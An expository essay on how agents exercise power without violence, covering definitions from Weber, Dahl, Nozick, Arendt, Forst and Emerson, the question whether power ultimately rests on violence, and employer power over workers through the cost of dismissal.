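# Power without violence: how one agent can impose its will on another by economic, informational, procedural and technical means

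## What power, violence, force and coercion are

Social scientists mostly use the word "power" for a relation between agents in which one gets another to do, accept or suffer something the other would otherwise have avoided. Its most visible form works through injury or the fear of injury, as when police clear a street with truncheons. But an employer, a landlord, a newspaper, a committee chair or the designer of a ticket barrier can also prevail over people who want something different, without touching them. Sociologists, political scientists and philosophers have tried for about a century to define power and distinguish it from violence, force and coercion, but they still disagree about how these concepts differ.

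The philosopher Daniel Little gives an example of how different means can achieve the same result. The owners of some beach-front houses want to keep the public off the sand in front of them. They could hire guards. They could use their influence in local politics to get residents-only gates put on every access path. They could get the publishers of local maps to hide the paths, so that families can't find the beach. They could pay for a campaign that convinces most people not to go because the beach is dirty, dangerous or out of fashion. Or they could offer to back the community groups pressing for access on three other issues if they drop this one, and warn them that if they press it, they may win the beach but will lose on the other three.

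The maps and the rumours are informational means, since the maps change what people believe about where the path is and the rumours change what they want. The gates are procedural in origin, because the owners get them by using the town's rules for deciding who may go where, but once built they physically block even people who never heard of the council meeting. The political trade is also procedural, because it keeps the question of access from reaching a decision, and it is economic in the broad sense that one side controls something the other needs and demands something in return. A plainer economic means, which Little does not list, would be to buy the only car park and charge a very high fee for a day's parking. Little grants that the gates are a doubtful case of power without violence, because the police can enforce the law of trespass. The false maps can mislead people without any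 such enforcement.

### Weber's and Dahl's definitions

The German sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization, Part III. Economy and Society*, defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can get his way "despite resistance", whatever the basis of that probability. He wrote that any personal quality or combination of circumstances could be the basis, and mentioned a monopolist who can dictate the terms of exchange, erotic attractiveness, and skill in discussion. He used a separate term, "imperative control" in this translation, for the narrower case in which a group will probably obey a specific command. Under these definitions, a big bank that pushes smaller banks into a cartel has power over them, but it lacks authority unless it can also give them orders and expect obedience.

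The German is slightly broader than the English. Weber (1921), in *Grundriss der Sozialökonomik, III. Abteilung, Wirtschaft und Gesellschaft*, wrote of getting one's way *auch gegen Widerstreben*, "even against resistance", so power could overcome resistance, but resistance need not be present. The definition can therefore include the families with the false maps, who do not resist because they do not know that anyone is working against them.

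In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the American political scientist Robert Dahl defined A's power over B as the extent to which A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. If a man on a street corner "commands" all drivers to keep to the right and they do, nobody would credit him with power over them, because they would have done so anyway. A policeman at a junction does have power over drivers when he sends them left or right, since most would otherwise have gone straight on.

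Neither Weber nor Dahl mentions violence in his definition. Weber explicitly leaves the basis of power open. Dahl defines power by its result and treats its base (the resources A can draw on) and its means (what A does with them) as separate facts to be established for each case. His examples of a president's bases of power over a senator are patronage, the veto, influence with the electorate and personal charm.

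### Dahl's measure, and what it misses

For the amount of power Dahl proposed a difference between two probabilities. Let *w* be some act by A and *x* some response by B. Then

M = P(B does *x*, if A does *w*) − P(B does *x*, if A does not do *w*)

where M stands for *Macht*, the German for power. His own illustration is a student, Jones, who has about one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl politely asks him to read it and the chance stays at one in a hundred, M is 0. If Dahl threatens to fail him and the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, M is 0.98.

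The same calculation applies to the beach. Suppose a potential visitor has a 0.4 chance of staying away on a given Saturday for ordinary reasons such as weather or traffic, and a 0.9 chance when the false maps are in circulation. Then M = 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. Of a hundred such people, forty would have stayed away anyway, and the maps keep fifty more away. If the owners instead hired men with clubs and the chance again rose to 0.9, M would still be 0.5, even though the two acts are morally very different.

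M reaches 1 when A unfailingly gets B to do what B would never have done otherwise, and it can fall below zero. Dahl imagines a son who responds to every request to stay home and mow the lawn by going swimming, and says the father has negative power over him. Intent does not affect M. A clumsy rumour that made the beach famous would give the owners negative power over the public, whatever they had intended. Dahl also warned against comparing unlike cases. He could get ten students to turn up for a Friday afternoon examination, and the New Haven police could stop about half the drivers near his office from overstaying the parking limit, but he saw no sensible way to say which had more power.

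The measure is hard to apply to power that someone holds but does not use. If owners could plant false maps but have not done so, a record of actual events will show no power. M still has a value in principle, because one can ask what would happen if they acted. The political theorist Steven Lukes came to believe that power "is a potentiality, not an actuality", a line from his later book quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005).

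Compliance in anticipation is even harder to measure. Suppose the owners financially ruined the last group that sued for access, and nobody has tried since. The chance that a new group stays quiet might be 0.95 whether or not the owners act this year, so M is zero just where their hold is strongest. The encyclopedia article *Nondecision Making* describes this pattern, in which the weaker party never makes its demand because it fears confrontation or sanctions. An analyst can correct the figure by choosing a different *w* and comparing the world in which the owners ruined the earlier group with one in which they did not, but must first suspect that the old lawsuit is the relevant act.

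Anticipation can also make an agent look stronger than it is. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, describe a president who sends Congress only the bills that most members will like. Congress passes all of them, but this does not give the president power over Congress. Dahl found the same problem in real data. He and two colleagues ranked 34 United States senators by how closely the Senate's decisions between 1946 and 1954 followed their votes. A senator who simply guessed how the majority would vote and joined it would rank first. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon and attributed it to the data. Observing what senators did before the vote would show that the chameleon had done nothing to influence it.

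Finally, the measure can miss power that works by changing what people want. Once the rumours have spread and almost nobody wants to go to the beach, the chance of staying away is close to 1 with or without a gate, so the gate scores almost nothing. The rumours would score highly, but only if someone had measured that chance before they spread. Lukes treated this shaping of desires as a form of power in its own right.

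### Power over and power to

Weber and Dahl both describe power *over* others. Another tradition starts from power *to* do something, an agent's ability to bring about what it wants whether or not anyone else gives way. Thomas Hobbes defined a person's power as the present means to obtain some future apparent good. Hannah Arendt saw power as people's ability to act together and distinguished it sharply from violence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theorists treat *power over* as one kind of *power to*, the ability to impose one's will on others, while others hold that the two are different concepts.

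A person can easily gain power to do something without gaining power over anyone. An owner who builds a pool in her garden has more power to swim but no more power over the strollers. Each kind of power can also increase the other. Strollers who organise gain the ability to act together, and if they then vote out the council that approved the gates, they have exercised power over the owners. Bachrach and Baratz warn against treating power as a possession. An apparent instrument of power works only on someone who minds its use. A president who threatens to campaign against a congressman, for example, has no power over him if the congressman expects the attack to win him votes.

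### Violence, force and coercion

Violence is intentional physical harm to a person's body. Threatening violence is separate, since a robber whose victim pays up has hurt nobody. Hardly any power would count as non-violent if violence also included smashed windows or poverty, as some writers use the word.

To use force is to get a result by removing the other agent's choice. The philosopher J. R. Lucas defined it more carefully in 1966, in a passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*. By his definition, a man is forced if something he does not want happens to him and he cannot prevent it despite all his efforts. He is also forced if something stops him, despite all his efforts, from doing what he wants and could otherwise have done by himself. Knocking someone out and taking his wallet fits this definition, and so does stopping him with a locked gate, which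 harms nobody.

Bachrach and Baratz draw the same boundary by asking who decides what B does. B still decides when A makes a threat, but A decides when A uses force. They imagine a sentry who orders an intruder to halt or be shot. If the intruder charges the gate and the sentry kills him, the sentry has used force because his threat failed. They reserve the word "power" for compliance out of fear of some loss. This is much narrower than Weber's or Dahl's usage and would exclude both the gate and the false maps.

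Coercion is getting another agent to comply by threatening to make it worse off if it refuses. Most recent work on coercion builds on a 1969 essay by the philosopher Robert Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his conditions, which a street robbery can illustrate. The robber aims to stop his victim from keeping her purse. He tells her that if she keeps it, he will bring about a consequence that makes keeping it less attractive than giving it up. She believes him and hands it over, partly to avoid that consequence.

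The case counts as coercion only if all of these conditions are met. If the victim thinks the gun is a toy and gives the robber the money out of pity, then on the majority view he has not coerced her, as Maximilian Kiener points out in *Coercion*. Some philosophers don't require success, because they regard coercion as a technique, which the robber has used whether or not it works.

Nozick's conditions for coercion do not require the threatened consequence to be bodily. Dahl's threat to fail Jones meets all of them if Jones reads the book in order to pass. By contrast, the mainstream view before 1969 identified coercion with force, violence or the threat of either, which made "non-violent" and "non-coercive" near synonyms. John Stuart Mill, however, thought that public opinion could coerce, and wrote that men might as well be in prison as shut out from earning their bread. Whether a threat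 to withhold work or trade is coercion is still disputed.

Some writers also count physical force as coercion. Kiener distinguishes physical coercion, which acts on the body, from volitional coercion, which acts through a choice, and Lucas considered imprisonment the paradigm of coercion. Under this broader definition, the gate would be coercive. Reserving "coercion" for threats has the advantage of keeping it distinct from "force".

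Inducement is getting compliance by offering to make the other party better off. According to Rummel's *Social Power*, coercion uses a threat to make a person choose between two things he does not want, while inducement uses a promise to make him choose between two things he does want. Persuasion changes what someone believes or wants by giving reasons the person can weigh, without threats or promises.

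Manipulation influences someone by bypassing or corrupting their judgement, usually without their noticing. A report that sewage has reached the beach is persuasion if it is accurate and manipulation if the owners made it up. Rummel's category of persuasion is broader and includes propaganda and even brainwashing. The family with the false map still chooses where to drive, though on bad information, so Bachrach and Baratz are wrong to classify manipulation as force on the ground that its target has no choice left.

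### Threats, offers and the baseline

The difference between coercion and inducement depends on the difference between a threat and an offer, which can be hard to tell apart. A robber who says "your money or your life" is making a threat. A company selling a life-saving drug could also tell a patient that they will die unless they pay, but that might be an offer.

A proposal is a threat if the outcome the recipient likes less would leave them worse off than the baseline, which is how things would otherwise have stood. If it would not, the proposal is an offer. For a robber's victim, the less-liked outcome is keeping her money and being hurt. People who keep their money normally come to no harm, so she would be worse off, and the proposal is a threat. For a travel agent's customer, it is paying nothing and getting no holiday. Strangers do not normally give away holidays, so he would be no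 worse off, and the proposal is an offer.

Telling a threat from an offer is easy as long as everyone agrees on what is normal. Nozick saw that "normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen, and he invented a case in which the two differ. A slave owner beats his slave every morning. One day he proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, since nobody should be beating the slave at all. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers when the two differ. The slave prefers the one without beatings, so the proposal counts as a threat.

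Michael Gorr wanted to settle every case by the recipient's preferences, even those where the two baselines agree. This goes too far, because an idle worker would prefer to be paid for doing nothing, and against that baseline any warning that he will lose his job for idleness becomes a coercive threat.

### Eight cases

The table compares eight methods of getting one's way on three questions. In the dismissal case, an employer says "do this or I will fire you". In the boycott, customers tell a shop they will stay away until it changes a policy. In the agenda trick, a chair keeps a popular proposal off the ballot. In the software block, a program will not carry out a command its user wants to give.

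| Case | Does anyone harm or threaten a body? | Is there a threat of any kind? | Can the target still refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery at gunpoint | Yes | Yes | Yes, at the risk of being shot |
| Locked gate | No | No | No |
| Dismissal | No | Yes, of losing the job | Yes, at the cost of the job |
| Boycott | No | Yes, of losing custom | Yes, at the cost of sales |
| Bribe | No | No | Yes, and be no worse off |
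| Lie | No | No | Only if the target sees through it |
| Agenda trick | No | No | In part: members can reject what is on the ballot but cannot vote for what is missing |
| Software block | No | No | No |

Of the eight cases, only the robbery is violent, and only the robbery, the dismissal and the boycott involve threats. Calling a boycott "non-violent" is therefore correct, but it leaves open whether the boycott is coercive.

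The last column follows neither line. A robbery victim can refuse, and some do. Rummel gives the example of a prisoner of war who tells his captors to go ahead and shoot, and he thinks this freedom to refuse makes coercion so unpredictable. The walker at the gate and the user of the blocked program face no threat, but they cannot refuse. Of the five cases without a threat, only the bribe lets the target refuse without penalty. Violent methods therefore do not always leave the target the least choice.

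The entries depend on details that the short labels omit. A boss who says "sleep with me or I will fire you" and a boss who says "do your job or I will fire you" get the same answers in all three columns. Kiener reports that philosophers who include moral illegitimacy in the definition of coercion count only the first boss as coercive. Their opponents reply that a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" is plainly coercing someone, even though he is within his rights.

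## Whether all power rests on violence in the end

Of the eight cases compared above, only the robbery involves a threat to anyone's body. A sceptic can reply that the comparison leaves out what happens when people refuse to comply. If the dismissed worker stays at his bench, the employer will call the police, and if a walker climbs the locked gate, a constable may carry him off the sand. On this view, most power looks non-violent only because people give in before anyone uses force against them.

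### The argument in three premises

The sceptic's case goes like this:

1. Wealth, contracts and offices depend on law.
2. Officials enforce law by violence in the last resort.
3. Whatever depends on violence in the last resort is the power of violence.

It follows that the rich, employers and officials all hold the power of violence, however politely they use it.

"In the last resort" here means after someone has refused every earlier demand. Suppose a tenant stops paying rent and ignores the landlord's letters. The landlord sues, the court orders the tenant out, and he ignores the order too. Bailiffs come and he bars the door. They break it down and drag him out, and if he fights, they may injure him. Nearly all tenants leave before it comes to that, and the sceptic thinks they leave because they expect to be removed by force if they stay.

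The American sociologist C. Wright Mills wrote in *The Power Elite* (1956) that "the ultimate kind of power is violence." He cited history as support. Before nation states took control of the means of violence, local strongmen and gangs ruled much of the world, and states made peace at home largely by taking such men into their service. Spanish highwaymen, for example, became men of the crown, then conquistadors, then soldiers of the queen.

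In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber defined the state as the community that successfully claims a monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. Under this definition, private people may use force only where the state allows it, as when a householder fights off a burglar. Weber meant the definition to describe modern states, since feudal lords had lawfully waged private wars. If he is right, every deed, contract and appointment in a modern state relies on force that the state controls.

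The legal scholar Robert Cover (1986), in *Violence and the Word*, made the strongest case about law. He described a convicted defendant who sits quietly through his sentencing and then walks to prison beside an escort. The scene looks civil, but Cover thought most American prisoners walk because they know that guards will drag or beat them if they don't. When Bobby Seale, a Black activist on trial in the 1960s, refused to behave as a defendant was expected to, the court had him bound and gagged. Cover chose criminal law because its violence is the most direct, but he was prepared to argue that property law also rests on violence, as the economist Robert Hale had argued decades earlier. For Cover, it was enough that officials are usually willing and able to use violence when people care passionately about an outcome and are ready to act; he did not think that every legal transaction involves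 it.

The sceptic can also point to places where the state does not enforce bargains. Drug dealers cannot sue each other for breach of contract, and some settle their disputes with guns. The sociologist Diego Gambetta described the Sicilian Mafia as a business that sells private protection where people cannot rely on the state's.

Defenders of the argument are right that calm does not prove consent. But they can count a beating as evidence of violence and the absence of one as evidence of a successful threat, so the frequency of violence cannot settle the question, and the premises have to be examined one at a time.

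### Powers that need no legal title

The argument covers wealth, contracts and offices, so it extends to all power only if every other kind of power also depends on law, and lying does not. In Little's example, the beach-front owners need the law to enforce their gates, but their false maps can mislead people without it.

A lie can work without money. The owners probably did pay the map publishers with money that the law protects, as a defender can point out, but a neighbour can send a family down the wrong lane with only his word. Two of Weber's own examples of a basis for power, erotic attractiveness and skill in discussion, also need no legal title.

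People can also prevail by withholding effort or approval. A father needs no legal power to stop speaking to his son until the son breaks off an engagement. Hannah Arendt's *On Violence* (1969) mentions a larger case, in which the doors of a New York subway train failed and the passengers refused the transit authorities' request to get off. The passengers, who held no office and owned no part of the railway, prevailed for four hours over authorities who had the law behind them. The line shut down during that time, which affected more than fifty thousand people.

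The sceptic's better reply is that the neighbour too relies on the law's violence, because without police the misled family could come back and beat him. But he needs that protection only if the family finds out he lied. While they believe him, they have no reason to attack him. Thieves and smugglers deceive each other without any police protection.

### Whether people obey from fear

Modern states back most of their laws with violence in the last resort. However, the sceptic must also show that people obey because of that violence. If they would keep the law anyway, the violence adds little to anyone's power. Suppose a tenant has a 0.95 chance of leaving when the court orders him to and bailiffs stand ready, and would have a 0.85 chance if there were no bailiffs. On Dahl's measure, the bailiffs account for 0.10, and the remaining 0.85 has some other explanation.

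The American social psychologist Tom Tyler (1990), in *Why People Obey the Law*, looked for that other explanation in Chicago. Interviewers telephoned 1,575 randomly selected residents, and a random 804 of them again a year later. They asked what people thought of the police and courts, what dealings they had had with them, and how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding, littering and drunk driving. Tyler could then compare changes in each person's attitudes with changes in their behaviour. People were more likely to comply when they thought the authorities legitimate, meaning entitled to be obeyed. Tyler concluded that this belief, together with the belief that the authorities were generally fair, mattered more than fear of punishment.

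He distinguished legitimacy from personal morality, which can conflict. During the Vietnam War some Americans fought because they accepted the government's right to send them, whatever they thought of the war. Others thought the war immoral and broke the law to oppose it. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, add that threats sometimes produce compliance but can also weaken people's own commitment to rules, so an authority that relies on threats may come to need more of them.

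The Chicago study is good evidence about ordinary residents and minor offences, although it relies on people's own reports of their lawbreaking. It is much weaker evidence about Cover's prisoners, since a man facing ten years in a cell has a far stronger reason to disobey than a driver at a red light. It also could not show what would happen without enforcement, because everyone in it lived in a city with police. Someone may pay taxes willingly and without fear, but only while she is confident that the state will make others pay. She might stop if the state lost the means to do so.

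Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments removed the threat of punishment. In the version he published in 1963, forty men came to a laboratory at Yale believing they would take part in a study of memory. An experimenter told each man to give another volunteer, the "learner", an electric shock for every wrong answer, moving up one switch each time from 15 volts to 450. The learner was an actor in the next room and received no shocks. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall, and soon afterwards he stopped answering. Whenever a participant hesitated, the experimenter told him to go on, using a series of prepared phrases that ended with "You have no other choice, you must go on." The men could keep their $4.50 fee whatever they did. Many sweated and trembled, but all forty reached 300 volts, and 26 of them, or 65 per cent, continued to 450.

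In later versions, obedience fell to about a fifth when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, and to a tenth when two people posing as fellow participants refused to continue. Replications have usually stopped early for ethical reasons. Jerry Burger reported in 2009 that 28 of 40 people were ready to go past 150 volts, compared with 33 of 40 in a similar version of Milgram's. In a Polish study published in 2017 by Dariusz Doliński and colleagues, 72 of 80 participants pressed the tenth switch, the highest used.

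Critics have attacked both the ethics of Milgram's experiments and his interpretation of them. Diana Baumrind objected in 1964 to the distress he had caused participants. Martin Orne and Charles Holland argued in 1968 that many participants had probably seen through the deception. In Milgram's own follow-up survey, only 56 per cent said they had fully believed the shocks were painful. Gina Perry and colleagues reanalysed his records in 2020 and found that those who believed this were more likely to stop. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher doubt that participants were obeying orders at all, because the experimenter's final prompt, the one most like an order, was the least effective. They think people continued because they identified with the scientific purpose.

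These criticisms lower the estimate of how many people would knowingly hurt a stranger on instruction. A participant who guessed the truth gave up very little by pressing the switches, so his compliance is poor evidence that he would have hurt anyone. But those who believed the shocks were real and continued did something that plainly distressed them, though they had no fear of being physically harmed. They may have deferred to the experimenter, trusted Yale or believed in science, and none of these explanations involves violence.

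Cover himself relied on Milgram, which is a problem for the sceptic. To explain how a judge's words could make jailers do things that most people find repellent, Cover argued that people who act within an organised hierarchy lose much of their normal inhibition against causing pain. Milgram had called this the "agentic" state, in which a person acts as the instrument of someone else's will. If that is how the law gets its violence, the violence depends on obedience that need not come from fear.

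### Dependence in both directions

Even if every power of wealth and office depended on violence, those powers would still not be the same thing as violence. A surgeon needs electricity to operate, but supplying electricity is different from performing surgery.

The sceptic's third premise, that any power which depends on violence is really the power of violence, also supports a conflicting conclusion. Violence depends on money, since police officers need wages, which are funded by taxes on people who earn money. By the same reasoning, the power of violence is really the power of money, so the premise cannot establish either conclusion.

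Mills asked why, if violence is the ultimate power, military dictatorship is not the normal form of government, since a standing army is strong enough to take over the society that pays for it. He answered that societies had kept officers content by recruiting them mostly from the ruling strata or their sympathisers, giving them secure jobs and, above all, giving them honour and prestige. He quoted John Adams, who thought that European soldiers' pay was far too low to explain why they risked their lives, and that they did it for the chance of glory and promotion. Mills did not think these arrangements always worked, and wrote that officers in the Spanish-speaking world had repeatedly tried to dominate the government or had marched on the capital. But where civilians did control armies, he attributed this largely to the status that officers were given. Two years later Mills (1958) still called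 coercion the final form of power, but added that people are not constantly at the last resort and that authority and manipulation also count.

A judge's power over a prisoner depends on other people in the same way, because police, jailers and wardens have to carry out the judge's orders. Cover used a 1979 trial to show what happens when a judge cannot rely on them. Herbert Stern, an American judge, presided over a special court in Berlin that tried two people for hijacking a Polish airliner with a toy gun. The jury convicted one of them, Hans Tiede, on a single charge. Stern no longer trusted the American government to respect any legal limits on what it did with a prisoner. He told its lawyers "I will not give you this defendant" and freed Tiede by sentencing him to the time he had already served.

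### The reverse argument

In *Of the First Principles of Government*, the philosopher David Hume extended the dependence of violence on obedience to all government. He asked why a few people so easily govern the many when "Force is always on the side of the governed", and concluded that rulers have only opinion to support them. A sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his own troops, the mamelukes or the praetorian guard, "like men, by their opinion."

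Hume used "opinion" to mean three beliefs: that the government is useful, that these rulers have a right to rule, and that people have a right to their property. He knew that fear and the hope of reward also move people, but he argued that neither can create authority. A tyrant by himself has only one man's strength. People fear him because they expect others to carry out his orders, so he must already have some hold on them. The hope of reward also depends on existing authority, because people naturally look to their friends for favours and would not look to a stranger who had no position from which to grant them.

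Hume's argument shows that a ruler cannot terrify everyone single-handed, but not that anyone must approve of him. Imagine ten guards who all want the tyrant dead. Each will mutiny only if he expects at least four others to join him, because a smaller mutiny would fail and the remaining guards would kill the mutineers. All ten obey if each expects nobody to join, but all ten mutiny if each learns how the others feel. Their weapons and wishes are the same in both cases, and only their beliefs about one another differ. Hume allowed for this when he wrote that a tyrant's power may rest on the "presumed opinion of others". *Of the Original Contract* describes a usurper whose followers may all wish for his fall but obey him because none knows what the others intend.

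Arendt separated power from violence more sharply. She defined power as the ability to act together, which belongs to a group and disappears when the group breaks up. Violence relies on weapons, so up to a point it doesn't need many people. She described the extreme form of power as everyone against one person, and the extreme form of violence as the reverse.

Revolutions were Arendt's main evidence. Governments have always been far better armed than their subjects, so revolutions would hardly ever succeed if weapons decided the matter. A government keeps its advantage only while soldiers and police obey. When they stop, the weapons can change hands within hours, as in Hungary in 1956. In May 1968, with student protests shaking the French government, President de Gaulle travelled to Germany to see his generals. Arendt pointed out that he had to win their support with concessions because he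 could not simply command it. She thought even slavery fitted the pattern, because the slaves outnumbered their masters, who kept control through solidarity among themselves. Gene Sharp later based a theory of non-violent resistance on rulers' dependence on obedience.

Arendt concluded that violence can destroy power but can never create it. In *Hannah Arendt's Reflections on Violence and Power*, the philosopher Richard Bernstein defends her distinction between violence and power but acknowledges that she knew how often the two go together. Part of her conclusion follows from her definition of power as acting together, by which a lone gunman has none. He has a good deal of power in Weber and Dahl's sense of power over others, and Arendt herself accepted that a gun produces the most instant and perfect obedience. Her real discovery is that although one person with a gun can rob a bank, ruling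 a country by violence takes many people who are willing to act together.

Arendt also thought that power could be coercive without violence. *Reflections on Violence* (1969), an earlier version of the essay, warns that undivided and unchecked power can produce a consensus "hardly less coercive" than violent suppression. An unrestrained majority, for example, may silence a minority without using violence.

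In *Noumenal Power*, the German philosopher Rainer Forst (2013) thought Arendt's contrast too stark and tried to include threats in his concept of power. His definition is close to Dahl's, but he adds that A must move B by giving B a reason that B accepts, whether good or bad. The reason can come from an argument, an order, a religious doctrine or a pointed gun. He calls this power "noumenal" because it operates through people's reasons and justifications. Like Bachrach and Baratz, he does not count force as power, since a man whom the police handcuff and carry away is no longer acting for a reason.

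Violence is often a sign that power has failed. A kidnapper has power while his captive's family takes his threat seriously. If they refuse to pay, he can still kill the captive, but he does not get the ransom. Forst makes the same point with a tank. People may welcome it as a liberator, fear it, or see it as an enemy they no longer fear. In the last case the tank can still crush them, but its commander has lost his power over them. Forst therefore denies that political power must ultimately have force behind it.

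Forst cannot treat violence simply as a sign that power has run out. A threat works through the victim's mind, as he says, but people usually believe it because somebody can carry it out. Forst also grants that violence can affect witnesses, so violence that fails against one person can increase power over those who watch. If a kidnapper kills one of three captives, he has failed with that captive's family, but the other two families may pay within the hour.

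### Objections to the reverse argument

Simon Susen's *The Seductive Force of 'Noumenal Power'* (2018) raises further objections to Forst. If all social power is noumenal, the word adds nothing, because there is no other kind of social power to contrast it with. Susen also thinks Forst has the order of explanation backwards, since people usually start with interests and desires and find justifications to suit them, often after they have acted. He adds that much power works through bodily habits that nobody reasons about, and that despots can be very powerful without offering any reasonable justification.

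Forst can answer the objection about despots, since he counts fear as a reason and does not require reasons to be good ones. But this answer makes Susen's complaint about the word "reasons" harder to meet, because if reasons include terror, the claim that power works through reasons excludes little besides direct physical force. Susen's point about interests, however, does not support the sceptic's view that all power rests on violence. A man who obeys his employer to get a promotion, and later tells himself he did it out of loyalty, still did not obey from fear of violence.

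A more serious difficulty for Hume and Arendt is that a ruler may need the loyalty of very few people. Arendt admits that the number of a tyrant's helpers in violence may be "rather restricted". In *Of the Original Contract*, Hume wrote that a bold man at the head of an army or faction can often establish his rule over a people a hundred times more numerous than his supporters. He succeeds partly because he gives them no chance to gather and count themselves. Suppose such a man has 1,000 soldiers and 100,000 subjects. Opinion may explain why the soldiers obey him, but the subjects obey because the soldiers will shoot them if they don't. It would be absurd to tell the subjects that their ruler depends on opinion when theirs makes no difference.

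The outcome also depends on how far those soldiers will go. Arendt thought that Gandhi's campaign succeeded because he faced the British, and that against Stalin or Hitler it would have ended in massacre and submission. She allowed one exception to her view that every government needs a basis in power. Robot soldiers, which were hypothetical when she wrote, could let one man with a button destroy anyone he pleased without anyone's support.

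Not all violence can therefore be reduced to opinion, nor can all power be reduced to violence. How much opinion and violence each contribute to obedience depends on who is obeying whom. In the usurper's country, the army obeys out of belief, while the people obey out of fear.

### Violence as a background condition

The sceptic is right that many powers, including most that come with property and office, are ultimately backed by violence. But a condition present everywhere cannot explain why one person prevails and another gives way. Suppose two towns each have 100 flats to let, the same property law and equally determined bailiffs. In one town 120 households want a flat, and the landlords raise the rent. In the other only 80 do, and the tenants get it lowered. The same violence backs every lease in both towns, which helps to explain why tenants who cannot pay don't just stay, but not why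 landlords prevail in one town and tenants in the other.

We can judge how much power depends on violence in each case by imagining the violence removed and everything else left as it was. If the police no longer removed trespassers, people would soon climb over the beach gate or cut its lock. An employer who could not have a dismissed worker removed could still stop his wages, so the threat of dismissal would keep much of its effect. The neighbour could still send the family down the wrong lane just as easily. But without the guards, most of the prisoners in Cover's courtroom would go home, so the court's power over them depends almost entirely on violence.

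## Power over people who depend on what one controls

An employer can stop a worker's wages without help from the police, but the threat frightens the worker only if he needs the money and cannot easily earn it elsewhere. The same is true of a landlord with a flat to let or a bank with money to lend. How much a worker, tenant or borrower will accept depends on how badly they want what the other party controls and on their outside option, which is what they would get by walking away.

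### Emerson's rule

The American sociologist Richard Emerson, in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), proposed the rule that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B's dependence rises with how much B wants what it gets through A, and falls with how easily B can get the same thing elsewhere, allowing for the effort and losses involved in switching. Emerson left the question of how these two factors combine to research.

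Emerson defined power as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, so A has power even while making no demands. This makes unused power easier to detect than with Dahl's measure, because an observer can look at B's alternatives without waiting for A to act. A builder who needs a loan in a town with one lender depends on that lender before the two have spoken. If a second lender opens, the first loses much of its power over the builder, though it is as rich as before. Emerson therefore thought it empty to say that someone "has power" without saying over whom.

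Emerson illustrated the rule with two children who have only each other to play with and who take turns. A third child moves into the neighbourhood and makes friends with one of them, A, but not with the other, B. A now needs B less, while B needs A as much as before. Emerson predicted that A would slowly come to dominate and that B would say yes more often, perhaps without either of them understanding why. He also reported two experiments in which people conformed more to a group the more they wanted from it, and less when other groups accepted them.

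Dependence usually runs both ways. Two people who cannot do without each other each have a lot of power over the other, even if neither dominates, whereas casual acquaintances have little. Emerson calculated A's advantage by subtracting B's power over A from A's power over B. The political scientist David Baldwin, in *Power and Social Exchange* (1978), explained why this is often impossible. If A can get B to play the piano and B can get A to rake the yard, there is no common unit for comparing their power. The subtraction makes more sense for an employer and a worker, since much of what each would lose if they parted has a price.

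Emerson's rule also implies four ways for the weaker side to improve its position. A builder facing a single lender can give up on the house or look for money in another town. He can also make the lender value something only the builder provides, such as prestige. Finally, all the builders can agree to borrow together or not at all, which leaves the lender with no other customers. Emerson saw the growth of organised labour as an example of this last method.

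People can also make submission less painful by changing the values it offends, but they remain just as dependent. Emerson imagined a girl with a strict upbringing who is desperate to date and relaxes her principles to meet a young man's demand. Giving in distresses her less, but he can still make further demands. She would reduce his power only by caring less about dates or finding someone else to date.

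### Jobs and the threat of dismissal

Under Emerson's rule, employers would have no power over workers who could always find an equally good job. The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that an employer who tells a secretary to type a letter is like a customer who tells a grocer which tin of tuna he wants, because all either can do about a refusal is deal with someone else.

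In *Power*, Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis (2007) reject this comparison because employment contracts are incomplete. A contract can fix a secretary's pay and hours, but it cannot specify how carefully she should work, and a court could not check how carefully she did. Bowles and Gintis call this kind of transaction a contested exchange because the two sides have to enforce part of the bargain themselves.

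The employer gets the effort he wants by making the job worth keeping. He pays a secretary more than she could expect elsewhere, checks her work from time to time, and dismisses her if he is dissatisfied. When most employers do this, wages settle above the level at which everyone who wants a job can find one. Someone out of work may offer to do the secretary's job for less, but the employer has reason to refuse, because at the lower wage that person would have little to lose by slacking. The unemployed therefore stay unemployed, which makes dismissal costly for the secretary and replacing her easy for the employer.

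A simple calculation gives the size of this power. Let *L* be the value of the job minus the value of the worker's outside option, and let *p* be the probability that refusing an order leads to dismissal. A worker who cares only about expected gains and losses will obey any order that costs her less than

*p* × *L*

Suppose the job is worth 45,000 over the next year, and she could expect 30,000 from benefits and later work if dismissed. Losing the job costs her 15,000. If refusal brings dismissal with probability 0.4, she will obey orders as long as the effort, discomfort or unpaid time they demand is no worse for her than losing 0.4 × 15,000 = 6,000. The table shows how this limit moves when one factor changes.

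| Situation | Cost of losing the job | Chance that refusal brings dismissal | Most costly order she will bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 15,000 | 0.4 | 6,000 |
| A new firm nearby starts hiring | 5,000 | 0.4 | 2,000 |
| The employer supervises more closely | 15,000 | 0.8 | 12,000 |
| The employer raises her pay by 5,000 | 20,000 | 0.4 | 8,000 |
| The next job is just as good | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

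The pay rise gives the employer more power over her, but she still gains from it. Even if he uses all of that extra power, she receives 5,000 more in pay and bears 2,000 more in burdens, which leaves her 3,000 better off. If her extra effort is worth 7,000 to him, he gains too. Bowles and Gintis conclude that, where contracts are incomplete, power can benefit both sides or harm the side without it. It can do harm because the employer can use it to impose things other than effort. A secretary who will put up with 8,000 worth of overtime will also put up with insults, or with running her manager's errands, if she minds them no more than the overtime.

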